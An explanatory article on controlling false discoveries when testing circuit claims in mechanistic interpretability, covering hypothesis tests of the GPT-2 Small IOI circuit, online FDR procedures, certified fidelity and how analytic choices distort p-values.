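# Controlling false discoveries when a research community tests circuit hypotheses one after another

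## Circuit claims, hypothesis tests and the false discovery rate

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, measure and alter the internal parts of a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its answers. Much of their work consists of reports that a small subnetwork, called a circuit, carries out a particular behaviour of a particular model. Each such report is a circuit claim, and any of them may be wrong. Statisticians have known for decades that a test that seldom errs on one hypothesis will still produce many errors over a thousand, and they have standard corrections for this. The usual corrections require all the results at once, but in a growing literature more results are always to come. Online false discovery rate control is a family of methods for testing hypotheses that arrive one after another, where researchers must decide on each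 before they know the later ones.

Research on controlling false discoveries among circuit claims is still young. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists multiple-testing frameworks for circuit validation among the tools statisticians could develop, and notes that researchers disagree on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or minimal. Meanwhile, the number of circuit claims is growing. After being trained once, the search program in *MechRL* (2026) recovers circuits for twelve behaviours of a single small language model, and it also works on a behaviour it was not trained on.

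### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and an MLP layer, which processes each word position separately. Later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so researchers can draw the computation as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims carries out a given task.

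Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" as the next word minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

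Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads, which take over the copying only when the regular Name Movers are disabled.

To check that these heads perform the task, an experimenter must switch off the other heads and see what the model can still do. This is called ablation, and it means overwriting a component's activation (its output on the current input) with a value that carries no information about the task. Zero ablation uses zeros, which tends to give noisy results because later components may rely on the usual average. Mean ablation uses the component's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves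 the grammar but removes the information about which name appeared twice. Patching uses the component's activation on one other input, such as a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat patching as one kind of ablation and also call it resample ablation.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone in this way, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. For IOI the usual measure is the percentage of the logit difference that survives:

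faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model)

The 26 heads fell short of the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, so their faithfulness was 87%.

Whether it is true that these heads implement IOI depends on what the claim is taken to mean. Wang and colleagues themselves found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the full model, so the model has resources the circuit lacks. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the same circuit's faithfulness, on a slightly different scale, at 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. On sentences where GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name, the circuit made the same mistake only 15% of the time under mean ablation. A circuit claim also has to specify which trained model it describes. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He,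 Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed, and found comparably accurate networks doing the same task with one attention head, with two, or with three or more.

### From a claim to a p-value

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement the researcher hopes to refute. For a circuit, the null hypothesis might be that it is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits from the same model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) builds tests along these lines. Suppose a researcher draws 50 random circuits and the candidate is more faithful than all of them. If the null hypothesis were true, this would happen with probability at most 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.005. That number is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme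 as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

The researcher fixes a test level beforehand, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. A rejection counts as a discovery, and the discovery is false if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value must be valid, which means that under a true null hypothesis it falls at or below any number x between 0 and 1 with probability at most x. A valid test at level 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

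Many circuit evaluations use only a point estimate of faithfulness, with no hypothesis test, and their error rate can then be much higher than 5%. He and colleagues scored candidate circuits on 100 prompts and accepted a claim whenever the score cleared the threshold. When a claim was false but close to the threshold, they accepted it 38% of the time.

### A thousand claims

Suppose researchers test 1,000 circuit claims, each at level 0.05 and with power 0.8, and 100 of the claims are true. The tests detect 80 of the true claims, but 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45, also pass. The literature then contains 125 discoveries, of which 45, or 36%, are false. This happens even when every test is run correctly, because the 5% error rate applies to the 900 false claims and not to the 125 discoveries that readers see.

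The arithmetic comes from Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, who applied it to candidate drugs. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If power drops to 0.3, which *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* describes as common in published neuroscience, the tests find only 30 of the true claims, the 45 false ones remain, and 60% of the discoveries are false. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, objected that the 36% figure assumes only a tenth of hypotheses are true. If 55% are true, only about 5% of the discoveries are false. Their arithmetic is correct, but as Colquhoun had already pointed out, one usually cannot know the share of true hypotheses. That share could easily be lower for an automated search that proposes circuits in bulk than for a researcher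 who spends months on one.

What one would like is a guarantee that holds whatever the share turns out to be. The oldest candidate is control of the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of making at least one false discovery. The Bonferroni correction achieves it by dividing the level among the tests, so that each of the 1,000 claims would have to reach 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This is a severe demand, and it makes sense mainly where one error spoils the whole conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that in many problems it does not, and that one false lead among fifty good ones matters less than one among two. They proposed to control a proportion. If a researcher has made R discoveries so far and V of them are false, then

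FDP = V / max(R, 1) and FDR = the expected value of the FDP

where FDP stands for false discovery proportion and FDR for false discovery rate. The maximum in the denominator sets the proportion to zero when there are no discoveries. Nobody can observe the FDP, since nobody knows V, but a procedure can keep its average below a chosen level. When every null hypothesis is true, every discovery is false and the FDR equals the FWER. In all other cases it is the same or smaller, which leaves room for more discoveries.

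Colquhoun used the term "false discovery rate" when asking how to interpret a single p-value. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, he granted that the name might have been a mistaken choice, because work on multiple testing uses it in a different context. His 36% is a ratio of two expected counts, while the multiple-testing FDR is the expected value of a ratio, but the two are nearly equal with 125 discoveries.

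### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also supplied a way to keep the FDR at or below a chosen level q. Given N p-values:

1. Sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × q/N, and find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below that number.
3. Reject the null hypotheses that belong to this p-value and to all the smaller ones.

Testing all N hypotheses at the same level a produces at most a × N false discoveries on average. Dividing a × N by the number of discoveries gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. For the thousand claims tested at level 0.05, the estimate is 50/125, or 40%, close to the true 36%. The procedure picks the highest a at which this estimate is at most q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the FDR is then at most q times the share of null hypotheses that are true.

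The guarantee reduces the number of true claims found. Suppose the thousand tests are independent one-sided tests on normally distributed measurements, with power 0.8 at level 0.05. At q = 0.05, the procedure would find roughly 33 of the 100 true claims, along with one or two false ones. Bonferroni would find about 8 true claims. The uncorrected tests found 80, along with 45 false ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. One family of outcomes produced 15 p-values. The five smallest were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. The fourth was for the most important finding, lower mortality in hospital. It is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value, 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, so the mortality result is significant under their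 procedure.

Adding seven comparisons with large p-values to the list lowers the threshold for fourth place to 4 × 0.05/22 = 0.0091. The mortality result, at 0.0095, is then no longer a discovery, although the mortality data have not changed. Adding two comparisons with very small p-values instead moves the result at 0.0201, which was not a discovery before, to seventh place out of 17. The threshold there is 0.0206, so the result becomes a discovery.

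This is why researchers in a growing literature cannot just rerun the procedure whenever a new paper appears. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, point out that the procedure requires all the p-values, so it does not suit cases where the number of future tests is unknown. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, observe that when a closely related procedure based on e-values is reapplied as results accumulate, a hypothesis can switch from rejected to not rejected or the reverse, possibly more than once.

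Scientists revise their findings all the time, but it is a problem if a circuit claim is withdrawn because other people tested unrelated circuits and found nothing. By then, much other work may depend on the claim. The IOI circuit, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), later served as a reference for judging automated circuit discovery, and the IOI task is now part of an interpretability benchmark. Fischer and colleagues draw a distinction that suits circuits well. Failing to reject a null hypothesis usually means only that the evidence was insufficient, so people seldom act on it and upgrading the result later does little harm. A rejection prompts action, and undoing it is hard. They therefore study procedures that may turn an old non-discovery into a discovery but never the reverse.

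### Online testing and sequential testing

In offline testing, the analyst has all the p-values before deciding on any hypothesis. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) defines online testing as the case where hypotheses arrive in a stream and the analyst must decide on each one from the evidence against it and the earlier decisions, without knowing how many more will come or what their results will be. The procedure must set the test level for the t-th hypothesis before its p-value is known.

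Testing every hypothesis at the same level does not control the FDR. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, consider a stream in which every null hypothesis is true. At a constant level of 0.05, with independent tests, the chance of at least one discovery after 100 tests is above 99%. Any discovery in such a stream is false, so the FDR is also above 99%. Choosing levels whose sum never exceeds 0.05, such as 0.025, then 0.0125, and so on by halves, controls the FWER, and therefore the FDR, for a stream of any length. But the tenth claim is then tested at a level of about 0.00005, and later claims have practically no chance of counting as discoveries. Most procedures that improve on this keep a limited reserve of error level, called alpha-wealth, which tests use up and each discovery partly restores.

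Sequential testing, which is easily confused with online testing, concerns a single hypothesis. The experimenter checks the data repeatedly as they accumulate and stops once the evidence suffices. An ordinary p-value is not valid under this procedure, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a significant result by chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applied sequential methods to the IOI circuit, using confidence bounds that remain valid however often one checks them. The score was recovery, the share of the model's normal behaviour that returns when one patches the circuit's activations from an intact sentence into a corrupted one. For a 13-head version of the circuit, 102 samples were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, whereas a cruder bound needed 1,875.

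That settles one claim efficiently but does not control the error rate across a thousand claims. For scans over many components, Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction for now and names FDR control as the immediate next step. The two kinds of testing can be combined in what Robertson and colleagues call a doubly sequential arrangement. Each experiment in the stream may stop early based on its own evidence, provided that its p-value is valid regardless of when it stopped.

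## What a statistical test of a circuit can establish

An FDR procedure works the same way whatever the null hypotheses are. If every null hypothesis in a stream is "this circuit is perfect", each discovery is a claim that a circuit has a fault. Controlling the FDR at 5% then means that, on average, at most 5% of the reported faults are false, but it doesn't limit how many bad circuits go undetected. Controlling the FDR of claims about circuits therefore requires checking whether rejecting each null hypothesis counts for or against the circuit, and what the null hypothesis compares the circuit with.

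In 2024 Shi and colleagues published five tests and applied them to six circuits. Two of the circuits are synthetic. A compiler called Tracr turned short programs into the weights of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so researchers know the true circuit in advance. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of its symbols are x's. The remaining four circuits came from studies of trained models:

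- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small;
- a greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues a phrase that occurred earlier in the text;
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

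For IOI, greater-than and docstring they ablated by patching in activations from an altered prompt, and for induction they used zeros.

### Tests that a circuit passes when nothing is found

The equivalence test starts from the idea that if a circuit does the model's work, neither should outscore the other more often than chance. The score for IOI is the logit difference. The null hypothesis is

| P(circuit outscores model) − 1/2 | < 0.1

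where the probability is over prompts. The test statistic is the distance between 1/2 and the share of prompts on which the circuit scored higher. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the true probability were 0.6, at the edge of the null hypothesis. The test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that scores a hair below the model on every prompt fails, while one that is far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the other half passes.

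The independence test concerns the complement, which is everything in the model outside the circuit. The null hypothesis is that the complement's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores across prompts, as they should be if the circuit holds all the information the task needs. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. Shi and colleagues shuffled the model's scores among the prompts many times and took the p-value to be the fraction of shuffles that gave a larger HSIC than the original data. That fraction can be exactly zero, which would reject the null hypothesis at any significance level. The usual remedy is to count the original data as one of the shuffles.

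The minimality test looks for edges the circuit does not need. For a given edge, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the circuit's score more than removing an unneeded edge would, in over 90% of comparisons. Nobody knows beforehand which of the circuit's edges are unneeded, so the experimenters add a random path to the circuit, assume it is superfluous, and remove one of its edges for comparison. The test statistic is the share of these comparison edges whose removal changes the score less than removing the tested edge does, out of 10,000 for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 for the other circuits. A Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many edges in one circuit, and a single rejection is enough to conclude that the circuit is not minimal.

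In each of these tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good or that an edge is needed, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null.

| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit outscored the model | p-value for independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | none, scores identical | 1.000 | passes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | passes |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | fails |
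| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | fails |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | reported both ways |

All four circuits from trained models fail the equivalence test. The Tracr circuits count as passes without being tested, because the formula would reject a perfect circuit, which ties with the model on every prompt and so never outscores it.

Shi and colleagues summarise these outcomes in a table of ticks and crosses, but the caption wrongly defines a tick as a rejection of the null hypothesis. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, the IOI circuit has a cross with a p-value of 0.01, and in the appendix, retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing. A registry that followed the caption would record the two Tracr circuits and the induction circuit as discoveries with p-values between 0.67 and 1.

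The docstring circuit is also marked as minimal, yet the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal. It adds that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the manufactured ones. The direction of the test may again explain the discrepancy. An edge with inconclusive data passes when the test has to show that it is redundant, but fails when the test has to show that it is needed.

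Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is called a type II error. In these tests it means endorsing a bad circuit, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. It could happen often, because a bad circuit is more likely to pass when there is less data. The IOI circuit's win rate of 24% is far outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%, and with 24 wins in 100 prompts the p-value is below 0.001. With two wins in ten prompts, the p-value would have been 0.18 and the circuit would have passed. The induction circuit passed the independence test on only 40 text sequences, and it is unclear how much dependence the test could have detected with that sample. The Bonferroni correction also favours the circuit, because it makes redundant edges harder to establish, especially in circuits with many edges.

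To get evidence for equivalence, researchers can swap the null and alternative hypotheses. The null hypothesis would then be that the circuit's chance of outscoring the model is below 40% or above 60%, and rejecting it would be evidence for the circuit. If the circuit outscored the model on 40 of 80 prompts, and the model outscored the circuit on the other 40, that would be enough to reject the null at level 0.05. Exact independence is harder to establish because no finite sample can rule out a very weak dependence, so researchers would first have to agree on how much dependence to tolerate.

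### Tests that a circuit passes by beating random circuits

The other two tests place the burden of proof on the circuit. The sufficiency test has the null hypothesis

P(circuit is more faithful than a random circuit) < 0.9

where the probability is over random circuits drawn from some reference distribution. Shi and colleagues drew 100 of them, counted how many were less faithful than the candidate, and computed the p-value from the binomial distribution. At level 0.05 the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100. If it beats all 100, the p-value is about 0.00003, and no result can give a smaller one without more random circuits. That floor matters for online procedures, whose levels can become very small late in a stream. The test also has limited power near its boundary: a circuit that is truly more faithful than 95% of random circuits would pass only 44% of the time.

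The partial necessity test compares what remains of the model after ablation. Its null hypothesis is that, in at most 90% of draws, ablating the candidate damages the model more than ablating a random circuit does. The count and the binomial p-value work the same way. A rejection in either test supports the circuit. Of the five tests, only these two produce discoveries that a reader would call circuit findings, so only their FDR would be an error rate for the circuit literature.

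In the sufficiency tests, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges. In the partial necessity tests, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model instead, the difference was no longer significant for the docstring circuit.

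For IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when ablation patched in activations from an altered prompt, but not when it set them to zero. A likely explanation is that patching the entire model makes it answer the altered prompt, whereas patching only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts into a state the model never normally enters. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from ablation is not enough on its own to judge a circuit.

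A circuit can also pass both tests while including edges that don't belong in it. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, starting with the least important, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, without changing faithfulness. A claim that all of these edges are part of the mechanism is wrong about many of them, but it would still count as a true discovery in a test that compares the whole circuit with random ones.

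Later papers still compare circuits with random ones, but more loosely. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. It uses the circuit's faithfulness to test sufficiency and the faithfulness of its complement to test necessity, and reports both as scores. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the complements scored between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as random circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ranks each of 75 circuits against 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and each circuit ranks first.

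### The choice of random circuits

If all 75 circuits ranked first against random sets of edges, the results would pass any multiple-testing correction. With the 0.9 quantile as the reference, each p-value is about 0.00003, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/75, or about 0.0007. All 75 null hypotheses may well be false, in which case there are no false discoveries to prevent. But each test establishes only that the circuit is better than 90% of random sets of edges.

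The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits, which is a low bar for a circuit found by search. If a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits and publishes the most faithful one, that circuit will almost certainly clear the bar. The test will then very probably reject its null hypothesis on fresh random circuits. This would be a true discovery in the statistical sense, even though the circuit is just the best of 1,000 random draws.

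The same data can give very different p-values, depending on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the candidate is a random draw from the reference distribution, the candidate has a probability of 1/101, or about 0.01, of ranking first among 101 circuits. None of the 75 circuits would then pass the Bonferroni threshold.

The size of the random circuits also matters. Shi and colleagues reasoned that if a circuit is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as the random circuit contains the whole mechanism. This favors large circuits, because a random circuit is less likely to contain all their edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 963 edges in the IOI circuit and 24 in the docstring circuit. If a random circuit kept each edge of the model independently with probability 0.9, it would contain all 24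 docstring edges about 8% of the time, and all 963 IOI edges practically never. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from whole paths between input and output, so the true figures differ, but the tendency is the same. The IOI circuit may therefore have succeeded against random circuits of 90% size partly because it has so many edges.

Changing the reference distribution therefore changes which claims are false, even when the circuits and measurements stay the same. With same-size random circuits as the reference, nearly every published circuit has a false null hypothesis. FDR control is then easy but accomplishes little, because there are few true null hypotheses to reject by mistake. A harder reference would consist of circuits that someone might seriously have proposed instead. Geng and colleagues made such alternatives for another purpose by replacing anywhere from one component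 to 75% of the components in a known circuit while keeping its size fixed. Competing search methods run on the same task could also supply alternatives. Many circuits would probably fail against these references, and the error rate among those that passed would be worth controlling.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The sufficiency test's p-value also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It accounts for the random choice of comparison circuits but treats the prompts as fixed, so the conclusion holds for that set of prompts. Asiaee's July 2026 paper, whose IOI result came up earlier, addresses the choice of prompts with a framework called Certified Interventional Fidelity. An evaluator must declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The claim is then about the average score over both distributions.

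For activation patching the score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in the corresponding run, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 become 0 or 1. The evaluator samples prompts and interventions, keeps a running confidence interval for the mean, and stops when its lower end reaches the threshold, say 0.90. Certifying the claim at 95% confidence amounts to rejecting the null hypothesis that the mean is below 0.90, at level 0.05. So the burden of proof is on the circuit, and each certificate is a discovery in the sense FDR control requires.

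Making a confidence interval valid under repeated checking widens it. After 2,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a sample size fixed in advance, gives a margin of 0.030 on either side. Extending that bound to cover every possible stopping point widens the margin to 0.070. Asiaee therefore prefers intervals based on betting, which are narrower when scores vary little. For IOI, their margin is only 0.005.

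The framework also lets an evaluator favor interventions that look likely to break the circuit. If the evaluator weights each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling, the weighted average still estimates the declared mean. In tests on a small image classifier, targeted sampling needed more samples than plain sampling. Certifying a good approximation took 131 samples with targeted sampling and 64 without. Showing that a poor one fell short took a median of 118 samples with a version that learned from past failures, compared with 88 for plain sampling.

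On IOI, Asiaee evaluated five circuits of increasing size in GPT-2 Small.

| Attention heads | Mean recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 | Samples to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

All five circuits pass both thresholds. The statistics are sound, and there is little reason to doubt that each set of heads recovers more than 90% of the behaviour on average. It is less clear what we learn about the mechanism when five different circuits pass the same test.

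### A threshold that every candidate passes

The three-head circuit consists of Name Mover Heads, which copy the answer to the output. The recovery experiment takes their activations from the run on the intact sentence, where earlier heads have already determined which name to copy, and puts them into the corrupted run. Because these activations already contain the answer, high recovery shows that the answer passes through these heads but reveals little about how the model computed it. A minimum score also does not penalise a circuit for containing too much, since restoring the three heads and some others will usually give a high score too, and restoring the whole model gives a score of exactly 1.

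A comparison with a random circuit would help, but Asiaee reports none for IOI. The image-classifier experiments do include a random comparison, and it shows that a random choice of units can be certified in at least one setting. The explanation there was a reduced version of a handwritten-digit classifier that kept only some of the 512 units in one hidden layer. The test swapped hidden activations between images in both the full and reduced networks and checked whether their answers still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, a version with 256 randomly chosen units agreed with the full network 95.4% of the time and was certified for 0.90 after 249 samples. A version with 384 random units needed 64 samples, the same number as the complete network.

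When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no reduced version reached the 0.90 threshold. The best agreed 68.9% of the time, and the random one of the same size agreed 52.1% of the time. In the other setting, even 256 randomly chosen units passed the threshold, although the networks were the same. The framework makes this difference visible because it requires the evaluator to declare the interventions, but it cannot determine which setting is right.

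Language-model circuits are just as sensitive. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), replacing the output of every head outside a set of 67 with its average over natural text eliminated the entire effect the circuit was supposed to produce. The faithfulness threshold also matters. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary and an adversarially trained model whose IOI circuits need the same number of edges to reach 85% faithfulness. At stricter thresholds, the ordinary model needs a much larger circuit. On the greater-than task at 95%, one model needs 2,000 edges and the other 8,000.

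A more informative claim is that some circuit suffices and nothing smaller does. He and colleagues tested claims of this form. In their experiments, a set of heads succeeds on a prompt if patching in its activations from another prompt makes the model prefer the other prompt's answer, and it suffices if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, a set of three heads suffices, while none of the 144 single heads and no pair does. Many candidates could have refuted the claim that nothing smaller suffices.

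Certification also takes many interventions. In seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, certifying that no single head suffices took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. Certifying that some set of at most a given size suffices took between 32 and 45,000, because finding one such set proves the claim. Of the 223 claims of this kind that He and colleagues audited, they certified 220, with an expected share of false certificates below 5.1% however the audits depend on one another. This applies FDR control to a single batch of circuit claims, and it is probably the closest existing model for what a shared registry might do.

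### Estimation and identification

Asiaee uses a distinction from causal inference to show the limit of such guarantees. Estimation means learning a well-defined quantity from finite data, while identification concerns whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest. FDR control deals with estimation by limiting how often sampling luck turns a false statement about a mean score, or about a rank among random circuits, into a discovery.

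Estimation errors are common enough to be worth controlling, and they become rarer with more data, though sometimes slowly. For claims that were false by half a percentage point, He and colleagues found an error rate of 38% with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

Identification errors do not shrink with more data. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated search methods on IOI, greater-than, docstring and an acronym task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness under patching, as the distance between its output probabilities and the model's, and how often it gave the model's own answer on new prompts (or, for greater-than, a correct answer). Depending on the search method, the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

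Some of that may be noise, since each measure used 100 prompts and the favoured circuit in the misjudged pairs was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Other gaps are too large for noise to explain. With zero ablation and deliberately altered greater-than circuits, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 53% of pairs, by an average of 25.5 percentage points. More prompts would only have made the wrong preference more certain, and "circuit A is more faithful than circuit B" would have been recorded as a true discovery.

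Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to ablation itself, which changes the inputs that the circuit's components receive. To check, they selected 100 misjudged pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the model's normal signals around both circuits. The better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness in 96 of the pairs. Their measure of answers on new prompts also relies on patching, so it is not an independent standard of truth, but it does show that two reasonable measures of the same circuits can disagree in a way that no multiple-testing correction would detect.

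A claim can also be wrong in assuming that a single circuit explains the whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual search methods average the importance of each edge over all prompts for a task and return one circuit. The methods assume, without testing, that the model handles every prompt by the same mechanism. If a model used one mechanism for some sentences and a different one for others, the averaged circuit could describe neither accurately and still be far more faithful than random circuits.

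Researchers can measure identification errors directly only where they already know the right answer, as with Tracr or with InterpBench, a collection of small models with built-in circuits. On one InterpBench task under zero ablation, altered circuits got a better faithfulness score than the built-in circuit in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, their answers agreed with the model's less often than the built-in circuit's did, by an average of 61 percentage points. Such models are probably a lenient test. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by the search methods, under patching, the wrong circuit got the better score in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and in 18.0% on the four tasks in ordinary trained language models.

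## How analytic choices undermine a reported p-value

Every online procedure assumes that its input p-values are valid. To compute one for a circuit, a researcher must first choose an ablation method, a metric, a set of prompts and a threshold. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can often get a small p-value even when the evidence for the circuit is weak. This freedom is usually called analytic flexibility.

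### The best of ten analyses

In a footnote to their review, Robertson and colleagues work out what happens when p-values are somewhat too small. Suppose that under a true null hypothesis a p-value P satisfies

Pr(P ≤ x) ≤ x(1 + ε) for every x between 0 and 1.

Suppose the chance that a true null hypothesis passes its test level is at most 1 + ε times the limit for a valid p-value, which has ε = 0. The standard online procedures with a target FDR of α then guarantee an FDR of at most α(1 + ε), because their proofs rely on validity to limit that chance. With ε = 0.2, a 5% guarantee becomes 6%.

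Selective reporting can make ε much larger. Suppose a researcher runs ten valid analyses of one circuit claim and reports the smallest p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the reported p-value is at or below x is at most 10x. So 1 + ε can be as high as ten, and the guaranteed limit on the error rate rises from 5% to 50%. With twenty analyses, it rises to 100%.

These are worst cases. If the ten analyses always gave the same p-value, picking the smallest would do no harm. If they were independent, a true null hypothesis would be rejected at level 0.05 about 40% of the time, eight times as often as it should be, and at level 0.001 about 1% of the time, almost ten times as often. Online procedures often use levels that small. In the earlier example of a thousand claims, of which 100 were true, running ten independent analyses per claim at level 0.05 would find practically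 all the true claims but also produce about 361 false discoveries. About 78% of the discoveries would then be false, compared with 36% when each claim got one analysis.

Multiplying the smallest p-value by ten corrects for running ten analyses, but readers who see only the published analysis can't make this correction because they don't know how many were run.

P-values can also be too small without any selection. Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, and prompts that share a template may well give similar scores, but standard tests treat them as independent. With 100 prompts from ten templates and a correlation of 0.3 between scores from the same template, the average score is only as precise as an average over 27 independent prompts. A one-sided p-value reported as 0.05 should then be about 0.20, and one reported as 0.001 should be about 0.05. The correct value is four times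 the reported one in the first case and more than fifty times in the second. This ratio keeps growing as the p-values shrink, so no fixed ε covers it and the α(1 + ε) bound does not apply. Averaging within each template first and testing the ten averages largely avoids the problem but leaves far fewer data points.

### Analyses that ask different questions

The factor of ten applies to analyses that test the same null hypothesis and differ only by chance. Researchers can solve that problem by choosing the circuit and the analysis on one set of prompts and computing the p-value on another. Prompts cost almost nothing, and some researchers already separate them. Geng and colleagues, for example, ran each search method from 30 random seeds per task, with 100 prompts per seed, and evaluated the resulting circuits on prompts that the searches had not used.

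Fresh prompts do not help when the analyses measure different things. The IOI circuit clears a faithfulness threshold of 0.9 under mean ablation but not under resampling, and more prompts will not change that. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* documents another such choice. An experimenter can keep only the edges that a search selected, or keep every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, keeping every outgoing edge raised the accuracy of one core set of edges by 85 percentage points.

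Each p-value may be valid for the specific question tested, but it is a mistake to treat it as a conclusion about the circuit in general. How much this mistake matters depends on how often reasonable analyses disagree.

### How much the circuit changes

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measured how much it varies. They used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge and keep the edges with the best combined scores. They studied IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and two versions of the billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They bootstrapped each set of prompts, drawing 100 new sets by sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each new set.

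The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 when the prompts were bootstrapped, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. The bootstrap figure may exaggerate how much circuits change, because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times.

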